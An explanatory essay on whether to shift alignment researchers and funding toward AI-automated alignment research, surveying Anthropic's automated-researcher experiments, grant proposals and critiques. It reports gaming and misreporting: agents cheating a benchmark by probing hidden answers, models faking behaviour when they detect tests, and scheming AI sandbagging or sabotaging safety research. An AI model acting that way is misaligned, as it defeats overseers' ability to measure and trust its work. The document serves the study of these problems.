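# The costs of shifting alignment researchers and funding before AI can do the research

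## What is being reallocated, and why

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than people. Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its competence or the morality of its task. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a 2026 article on the news site Transformer, gives two examples: an aligned system may be too incompetent to do what its user asks, and a system that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

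Many people who fund or do alignment research expect AI systems to take over much of it within a few years. In automated alignment research, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do most of the work, from proposing ideas to running experiments and writing up results. Some organisations are already preparing through reallocation, which means moving funding, hiring or researchers' time away from work they expect AI to do soon. Whether that is wise depends heavily on which work AI takes over first, because alignment research covers very different activities.

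### Three kinds of alignment work

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical, conceptual and direct alignment work. Empirical work means designing and running experiments on AI systems, given some notion of what the researchers are aiming at. Conceptual work is theory and judgement about what alignment is, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

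An experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) illustrates both empirical work and its automation. Anthropic gave nine copies of its Claude model the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker one's guidance, as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered, from 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method then produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, and some agents tried to game the score. Anthropic warned that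 it had chosen an unusually convenient problem, with a single objective measure of success.

For direct work, the closest example is a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026. The company asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the chosen safety measures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

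Conceptual work is harder to automate because an agent has no verifiable signal that it has made progress. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment", roughly the case of an AI that only appears to share its developers' aims. The definition has to be precise enough that someone could write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Cotton-Barratt also counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work, although in practice it is hard to separate from experiments and is often the hardest part of them. Both Anthropic experiments began after people had done this conceptual work by deciding what to measure.

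This distinction matters for funding because automating empirical alignment research takes largely the same abilities as automating AI capabilities research, which companies are pursuing anyway. Cotton-Barratt concludes that speeding up this automation is not a priority, and that complementary work, such as better specifications of what to measure, becomes more valuable. But automating conceptual research well would come close to solving the whole problem, since the same systems could then prepare the other two kinds of work. A forecast that "AI will do alignment research by 2028" could therefore come true for empirical research without coming true for conceptual research.

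### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

The plan to automate alignment research predates the systems that now make it look feasible. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's stated goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its efforts (OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI reasoned that existing training techniques rely on people to judge a model's behaviour, and that people will not be able to judge systems much smarter than they are. The team planned to use AI to help evaluate other AI, automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and test the procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether it caught them. OpenAI gave the team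 four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team lasted ten months. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, while the company said it would integrate the work more deeply with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

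Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the researchers leaving OpenAI that year, are co-authors of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical report on the nine Claude agents, which addressed the same weak-to-strong problem. The report's stated motive is that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, goes further. In its last phase, when models are broadly superhuman, automated systems do the remaining safety research better than people could, so the need for human alignment research would largely end.

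By 2026 the leading companies had set dates for parts of the plan. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which OpenAI says could also be an automated alignment researcher. The Decoder's report on the original roadmap described the 2028 system as fully autonomous, but OpenAI now describes one that works under human supervision. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, though, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least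 one human intervention.

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Anthropic argued in its August report that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research otherwise falls behind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls automation "a leading proposal" for aligning superhuman AI, though it argues that this approach could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

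The timetable is less settled than those dates suggest, because some of the people in charge of it want to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was hoping for a slowdown. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anyone who reallocates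 now therefore has to predict politics as well as technology.

### The size of the field

The reallocation involves a small number of people. According to Transformer, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many did by 2025. These researchers work at AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities. The counts are rough because they cover AI safety research in general, not only alignment, and miss company staff who work on safety some of the time. Many newcomers enter through fellowships, whose organizers expect more than 2,000 people to finish in 2026.

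The group that hands out philanthropic money is smaller still. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. Hazell, who had just left a grantmaking job, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. These people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, for policy work as well as technical research, and Hazell expected the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. That would be roughly $17 million to $33 million per full-time grantmaker.

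Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Hazell also lists Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Astralis Foundation, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Public money has also begun to arrive. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. AI companies separately pay for their own alignment staff.

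A few dozen people control most of the philanthropic funding, so a change in their expectations about AI can quickly redirect much of the independent field. The field is also shorter of people's time than of money. Hazell describes plausible proposals that funders rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them. Spending a million dollars on computing power therefore need not reduce spending on salaries, but a senior researcher who spends a year building automation tools gives up a year of other work.

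### Four forms of reallocation

People use "reallocation" for at least four different moves, and the evidence that each is happening varies a good deal.

Money is already going into compute for safety research, but it is hard to show that this spending is replacing hiring. Africa reported in March 2026 that one group, which he did not name, was spending millions more on compute for safety research, and he expected the money to go into infrastructure for running experiments at scale. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model) at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is comparable to a salary. But OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation, and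 neither source identifies a post left unfilled to pay for compute.

Hiring fewer people for routine work is so far only a proposal. In a strategy note for a research team, Africa predicted that within 6 to 12 months AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as implementing a method from a paper, running benchmarks on a new model or proving a lemma when the proof strategy is clear. He concluded that the field should stop funding people primarily for such tasks and invest in researchers with good research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing before the results are in. There are some signs that demand for routine human help is falling. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. However, that team moved on to other improvements, and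 OpenAI did not report cutting any jobs as a result.

The best-documented change is that some researchers have moved to building tools for automation. Anthropic's two experiments took the time of staff and fellows who could have been doing alignment research by hand, and the company has released the code. Africa also mentions early schemes to automate projects at LASR Labs, a London research programme, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. The total number of people who have moved is unknown. The Anthropic work is itself alignment research by most definitions, so it is more a shift within the field than a departure from it.

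Dropping slow research programmes is the most speculative of the four. Such programmes are foundational: they are long-running conceptual or mathematical efforts to explain how capable agents or learning systems behave, and they have no near-term product. The reasoning in *The Checklist* seems to count against them, since a programme that needs a decade looks like a poor investment if automated systems will soon do the remaining work better. There are signs that labs invest little in theory. Africa heard that Google DeepMind had difficulty filling theory posts, and had the impression that Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI was training models for loosely defined tasks without working on the underlying theory. Neither observation shows that anyone closed a programme because they expected AI to take it over. OpenAI did turn away from theoretical approaches when it broke up its Superalignment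 team, but Kahn reported that its leaders justified this by the value of testing the models they were then developing. Africa recommends that funders pay for more theory as routine work gets cheaper.

Critics of these moves have four concerns. If junior jobs disappear, too few newcomers may become senior researchers. Foundational research that funders put off now may not be ready when AI developers need it. The field may have too few experts who can tell sound AI-produced research from research that only looks sound. And if automation arrives later than planned, a field that has already cut back on people and long-term work will be less able to do the research itself in the meantime.

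## The case for moving people and money toward automation now

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the fullest case for automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). His argument starts from two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the safety loop, people safely use AI systems to get better at handling the next ones. Once AI does most of the work in the capabilities loop, progress could become very fast. If safety work still depends on human researchers, who are scarce and slow, they will probably run out of time.

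Carlsmith grants that the alignment problem might need only a little work, AI progress might turn out to be slow, or governments and companies might agree on a long pause. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these, so he concludes that AI has to do much of the safety research too.

### Building the researcher first

Carlsmith also has an argument that does not depend on a race. He proposes that the field aim for what Jan Leike had called a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If people could build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) without AI help, they could also build this automated researcher. An aligned superintelligence would qualify as one, and a weaker system should be no harder to make safe. The automated researcher could then help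 them align a superintelligence, probably faster than they could alone. People might also be able to build the automated researcher even if they could not align a superintelligence on their own.

Carlsmith concedes that building a helper first is not always efficient, and gives folding laundry as an example. It makes sense when a task is hard to do alone, when the helper would contribute a lot, and when building the helper is much easier than doing the task. The last condition is disputable, because building the helper first saves little effort if safely automating alignment research involves nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts that it does, because he expects superintelligence to bring distinctive problems.

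Carlsmith's route to the automated researcher starts with empirical work, where experiments help people tell good research from bad. Automated empirical researchers would then do a huge amount of work on ways to check conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If a method of supervision let them succeed, that would be some evidence for using it where nobody knows the answer. The plan depends on people getting this far without major conceptual advances that no experiment could test, and Carlsmith is only cautiously optimistic about that.

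These arguments don't show how many people should move today. Carlsmith says he is not arguing for a specific split between automating safety work and doing it directly.

### Why start before the systems are ready

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made the case for starting at once in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). He thinks it plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely determine whether AI is the best or worst technology people have ever built. By then, companies could be running thousands of copies of a system as productive as a top researcher. Hobbhahn argues that telling such a system to "solve alignment" would be a bad plan because the instruction is too vague, its users would not know whether to trust the system, and they could not judge its answer unless they had already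 thought hard about how to measure success.

Hobbhahn gives several reasons why the preparation cannot wait. AI will do little to speed up some of it. Improving hardware security, changing a company's habits and winning its leaders' support for a large training run can each take months or years. Tasks will also become automatable at different times, and he expects AI to take over much of the technical work on evaluations well before it can help much with threat modelling (working out how a system might cause harm). If the field fails to use the earliest capable system, it loses progress and the next system is less safe. The order of the work matters too. A model that recognises a test may fake good behaviour, so researchers need ways to measure that recognition before they rely on the test.

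Hobbhahn separates pipeline automation, in which AI carries out procedures that people have designed, from research automation, in which it also comes up with the ideas. In 2025 he thought many safety pipelines were ready for automation but was much more sceptical about automating research. For research, he suggested that people in some fields spend a meaningful share of their time writing up well-defined projects for future AI systems instead of carrying out projects themselves. This would directly reallocate the time of people who know which projects are worth doing.

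He also conceded that he expects AI systems as good as top safety researchers to make almost all of this preparatory work obsolete. The work's benefit is a head start of a few months or years, during which each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

In a later post, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn put sums on the idea. He wants funders to aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety across the whole field over the next two to three years. Ordinary growth in salaries and organisations should continue, but he does not think it can absorb money that quickly. Automated labour could. His earlier post had suggested starting small, with a $2.5 million organisation that would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on computing for experiments and $400,000 on a final test of scaling. In that test the organisation would keep doubling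 its spending, up to a last run of $200,000, to see whether safety kept improving. The later post describes grants that grow in three steps:

| Step | Total | Running the automated work | Staff and other costs | Staff and other costs as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method scales | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 40% |
| Extend the test | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 29% |
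| Run it at full scale | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 7% |

To move up a step, a team would have to show that more spending buys more safety on a measure it had agreed with the funder. One possible measure is the number of distinct, seriously misaligned concepts that an automated search finds inside a model, with a human expert confirming that they are serious. The last two steps might be only a few months apart. The team would also have to publish enough detail to benefit the public.

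The obvious weakness is that teams may improve the measure without improving safety. Hobbhahn accepts this and says that funders should probably stop a programme if it happens. A commenter on the post argued that because $100 million is a sizeable part of all the money available for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, a good score should mean that the team has removed a sizeable part of the risk. A count of misaligned concepts seems unlikely to show that. Hobbhahn is most confident about monitoring AI systems, where Apollo is developing a product. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where he found models surprisingly weak and expects many grants to fail early.

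Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, make a broader case for moving people toward useful AI applications, including datasets for automating alignment research. They argue that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it gets a protective tool in place before the danger it protects against. One group can also build such a tool without the wide agreement that delaying a dangerous capability may need. Cotton-Barratt narrows that advice in a 2026 essay, arguing that companies will automate empirical work anyway.

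### The consistency argument

If AI will soon do alignment research, human work on it now may make less difference than it seems to. Anthony DiGiovanni made this point in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a short post about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). People often tell s-risk researchers that their work matters less than alignment research because aligned AIs could do it later. DiGiovanni replied that the same reasoning should lower the value of alignment research, since leading companies plan to delegate much of it to AI too.

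The counterfactual value of a piece of work is how much better things go than they would have without it. If a research result is worth *V*, and AI would produce it in time anyway with probability *q*, then human work on it is worth roughly (1 − *q*)*V*, plus any benefit of having the result earlier. At *q* = 0.9, the first term is only a tenth of *V*. Anyone who uses a high *q* for s-risk research and a *q* of zero for alignment research needs to explain why they differ.

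The argument works for tasks that AI can do safely before anyone needs the results. One commenter on DiGiovanni's post accepted it without reservation and said they already discount alignment research for this reason. But the argument fails for work that must be done before delegation is safe, because *q* depends on that work. DiGiovanni gives three examples. People need practice at alignment research to recognise good work and to supply examples for training AI. They also learn how hard the problem is by trying it themselves, which bears on whether anyone should deploy the systems at all. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, people have to align the first one correctly. Carlsmith sees the same circularity, since people can't rely on the first trustworthy automated researcher for the help they need to build it.

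DiGiovanni's argument also relies on two claims that he describes as plausible. One is that companies will align models on tasks people can evaluate, because they need to in order to sell useful products. The other is that people could get help with harder tasks from purely predictive models, which do not act as agents and so pose little risk of taking control. The second claim does not fit well with the automation companies are now building. For example, the systems in Anthropic's experiments are agents, and some tried to cheat.

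The discount applies to automation tools as well. If Hobbhahn is right that better AI will soon overtake almost all of today's preparation, most of that preparation's value also comes from having it early. So the consistency argument favours whatever the field needs soonest and AI will not supply in time, whether that is tools or research. DiGiovanni concluded that alignment work is probably still more likely than s-risk work to make a difference to its target, but that people exaggerate the gap.

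### What Anthropic's automated researchers have done

The best evidence that AI can take over some of this work comes from Anthropic's two experiments of 2026. In April's weak-to-strong study, nine Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23%. The researchers spent their time tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents started with working versions of those methods and could submit answers to the scoring system any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these unlimited submissions effectively let the agents practise on the test set.

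Tests on new material are therefore more informative than the 97%. Anthropic applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding tasks not used in the search. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. In the unsuccessful test on a production model, the gain was only half a point. According to Anthropic's summary, that test used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it used one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the 97% method, which Anthropic did not report trying at that scale.

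People still contributed to the agents' success. When the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, the group did much better than when all nine chose for themselves and soon settled on similar ideas. But giving the agents a detailed, fixed workflow, from proposing an idea to running the full experiment, made them perform worse than giving them none. The agents also found ways of cheating that the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

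The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. Its ten kinds of misbehaviour included deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

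The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

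The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the type of misbehaviour. For all ten types, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and averaged 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

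Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is inflated because it was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six proposals, while the agents' figure comes from the best results of their searches. Anthropic put the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

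More surprisingly, in 60 further runs, agents performed about equally well whether they started from one of the human ideas (30 runs) or chose their own direction (30 runs). Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems.

Human research is still needed, because both groups of agents read the same published literature before they began. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one technique that people had already published. When the researchers removed the literature review from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. The experiment shows that an expert's suggestion adds little when an agent can already read what experts have written and test dozens of variations, but we can't infer from it how agents would do on a problem with little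 published research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, that the fixes also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten main runs. In five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

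Both experiments used tasks that a computer can score. In August, people vetted each benchmark by hand, reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers. When an agent had only one benchmark to improve, its method did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also note that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour may have no benchmark, and that some serious problems may appear only when an AI works for days. Agents could not try 150 solutions to such a problem in 48 hours, so alignment might progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

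Within those limits, the results support Hobbhahn's case for starting early. About a year after he doubted that AI could automate research, agents were inventing and testing methods on their own. The results also suggest that building good benchmarks and hidden tests has more lasting value than designing step-by-step workflows. Both studies depended on such benchmarks and tests, while the step-by-step workflow hindered the work.

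### Whether compute displaces people

Supporters of a shift say it need not take money from human research because there is enough for both. A commenter on Hobbhahn's grant proposal argued that funders are not short of resources and could pay for such grants without cutting funding to any existing organisation. Hobbhahn's own plan also supports this view, since the amount for staff and other costs rises from $2 million in the first step to $8 million in the last, even though its share of the total falls from 40% to 7%.

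A lot of new money may be coming. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Not all of the money will go to AI safety, because global health and animal welfare groups also hope for a share. Many employees also cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) had reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on two such listings.

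Until that money arrives, a few very large grants could still crowd out other work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from its main partner, Good Ventures, to AI grants in 2026. A single $108 million grant would take about 11% of that. Coefficient Giving also disputes that the field has plenty of money. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* calls total funding "still too low" and says the organisation can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. So good projects do lack funding, at least from some sources.

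The new money also depends on how well AI companies do. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted relayed Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that company employees and several major funders hold much of their wealth in AI. Donations could therefore shrink if AI progress stalled, which is also when the field would need human researchers for longer.

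Even with plenty of money, the field cannot quickly add experienced people. Wen and colleagues argue that automating well-defined problems gives researchers more time for vague and risky ones that need human judgement. They also expect designing good tests, which takes expertise, to become the main bottleneck. The August study shows that the sums can be small. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, not counting the processors that train the models. One human researcher cost them $1,200 for eight hours. At those prices, compute takes little money away from salaries. But someone still has to decide what the agents should measure and whether the results mean anything, and more compute creates more of that work.

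Grantmakers are short of time too. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could focus on strategy and on finding people to run new projects, although it would have preferred to keep the call open as well.

Access to AI companies is another constraint. A commenter on Hobbhahn's first post argued that automating research requires frontier models, a lot of compute and good tools, so people who want to do it might be better off on a company's safety team. Another commenter, who was raising money for an independent organisation, replied that outsiders get new models early enough and that the real obstacle is building the infrastructure, which could take more than two years. Anthropic's experiments partly support both views. Most of the August work used small open models that outsiders can run, but only Anthropic could test whether Claude Sonnet 5 could fix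 an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders can therefore develop methods, but they need a company's cooperation to test them on the most important systems.

Those companies also attract senior people from elsewhere. Carlsmith, for example, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

### How the plan could fail

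Carlsmith's essay lists many ways automation could go wrong. AI might produce research whose flaws reviewers miss, or it might be scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming AI could sabotage safety research or hold back good work it could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, though underperformance alone does not show that a model is scheming.

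The remaining failures are more practical, and Carlsmith considers them extremely serious:

- **Too little data.** Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent research to train on and few experts who can give feedback.
- **Too little tedious work.** AI tends to do well at tasks that people have worked hard to make it good at. Someone has to build the tools and interfaces for alignment research and sort out problems in training.
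- **Too little investment.** A company could have a capable automated researcher and still not give it enough compute, staff or attention from its leaders.
- **Too little time.** The automated researcher might arrive so late that it cannot finish the work before much more dangerous systems exist.

Carlsmith admits that he has no answer to these problems beyond putting in the work, money and time. The data problem complicates the case for moving experienced researchers out of ordinary alignment work, because future systems would learn from their research and feedback. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a discouraging precedent for investment.

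Carlsmith also shares the concern that talk of automation will make people complacent, and he stresses that human labour still matters a great deal, especially before automation arrives. Another worry is starting too soon and spending months on something that would have been far easier with the next model. The workflow that held back Anthropic's agents is a small example. Carlsmith agrees that the field should watch for this, which is one reason he leaves open how much effort to move now.

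The promise of automated safety research might also give companies cover for building dangerous systems, or distract people from efforts to slow AI down. Carlsmith replies that automation deserves a substantial share of effort on its merits, and that people should find other ways to prevent its misuse. But he thinks rushing through alignment research while AI is rapidly improving itself would be extremely dangerous, even with excellent automated researchers, and that extra time would still be very valuable.

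## Two alternatives: a human-led field, or a shift limited to routine work

Carlsmith wants both automation and extra time. Others doubt that automation should be the plan at all. They think humans must keep doing alignment research themselves, or governments must slow AI development, because nobody can count on AI to do the work safely and soon enough. A third group accepts automation for routine work but wants to spend more on the people who decide which research is worth doing.

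### Why capabilities may speed up more than alignment

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), Simon Lermen of MATS, a research and mentoring programme in AI safety, argues that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. His main reason is that capabilities are easier to score. An agent trying to make a model better at programming can measure its progress on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. The best publicly reported model scored about 20% on it when it came out in 2024, and several models had passed 85% by early 2026. Lermen overstates the case when he adds that a model can't fake high performance, since he has complained elsewhere that models cheat heavily on benchmarks. But users soon notice if a model can't write working code.

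Alignment researchers mostly lack such numbers. They want systems that are honest, don't seek power and accept correction, but they struggle to define those properties, let alone score them. Some questions are conceptual, such as what a system should do in an emergency when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

Test scores are harder to trust when models recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of that awareness in 29%. Suppressing the internal signal made the model misbehave somewhat more often. Lermen also cites a 2025 Google DeepMind study that found no worrying level of stealth or situational awareness in the models of the time.

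He expects the gap to compound. If *C* is an AI system's ability to do AI research, and the system improves that ability at a rate proportional to *C*, then

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, so *C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(*kt*)

which is exponential growth. Progress is already fast without this loop. AI companies' computing power has doubled about every 7 months, while better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given performance about every 8. Together, these trends double effective computing power every 1/(1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7 months. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or a shortage of chips could break the exponential. Carlsmith's safety loop could in principle grow in the same way, but it would need a similar *k*, and the scoring problem is a reason to expect a smaller one.

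People could not read everything the agents produce, either. Lermen describes a possible future in which 10,000 agents each generate 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. Anthropic already runs thousands of alignment agents in parallel, according to Lermen's paper, but Wen and colleagues ran nine.

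In an earlier post, *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Lermen listed what would have to go right for AI to solve alignment. AI progress must be slow enough to leave a usable period in which AI becomes good at alignment research. People must have clear goals to give the AI, and others must not use the same period to build something dangerous. The problem must also be solvable through large amounts of ordinary work, which Lermen doubts. He compares alignment to digging through sand that probably has bedrock underneath, where more shovelling doesn't help.

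There are two good objections to this argument, one of which concerns the length of tasks. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI ...* argued that future capabilities research will depend on tasks that take months, which AI will still fail at. Many areas of alignment research, the commenter said, can progress through tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter gave significant probability both to alignment keeping up and to capabilities coming first. But if serious misbehaviour appears only when a system works for days, as Chen and colleagues warn, some alignment experiments will also be long.

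The other objection came from a commenter on Lermen's post, who accepted that AI will speed up capabilities first by default but saw this as a reason to work harder to automate alignment now. Hobbhahn's case for early preparation has the same logic. Both arguments work only if effort can close the gap. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of preparation would be enough and only laws or social pressure could help.

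Anthropic's experiments fit both views. Lermen complained in 2026 that supporters of automated alignment had produced nothing interesting with very capable models. The agents that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in August are a reasonable counterexample, but they worked on failures that people already knew how to score. Making more alignment problems measurable can therefore close part of the gap, but people still have to do much of that work.

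### Whether companies would use AI for safety

Michael Dickens, who researches and donates to AI safety work, doubts that companies would assign human-level AI to alignment even if it could do the job. Most of the human researchers at AI companies work on capabilities, and he expects the companies to divide AI labour in the same way. A company might promise to switch to safety once its systems became dangerous, but its nearest competitor would then be only a few months behind, so it would still have the same competitive reason to keep working on capabilities.

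One reply is that a small share might be enough. Suppose a company gives 5% of its research labour to alignment, and AI then makes all its researchers far more productive. The alignment effort grows as fast as the capabilities effort. More generally, if a share *s* of the labour goes to alignment, and AI multiplies productivity by *a* in alignment and by *c* in capabilities, the ratio of the two efforts is

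[*s*/(1 − *s*)] × (*a*/*c*)

At *s* = 5% and equal speed-ups, the ratio stays at 1 to 19. If AI speeds up capabilities twice as much as alignment, the ratio falls to 1 to 38. Dickens's worry is about *s* and Lermen's is about *a*/*c*, and each makes the other worse. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough, because that depends on how hard alignment is. A shortage of computing power could raise *a*/*c* by slowing capabilities research more than alignment research.

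The record partly supports Dickens. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team anything close to the computing power it had promised. Anthropic has used its models for alignment work, but its April experiment cost too little to show what the company would do if safety work competed with a major training run.

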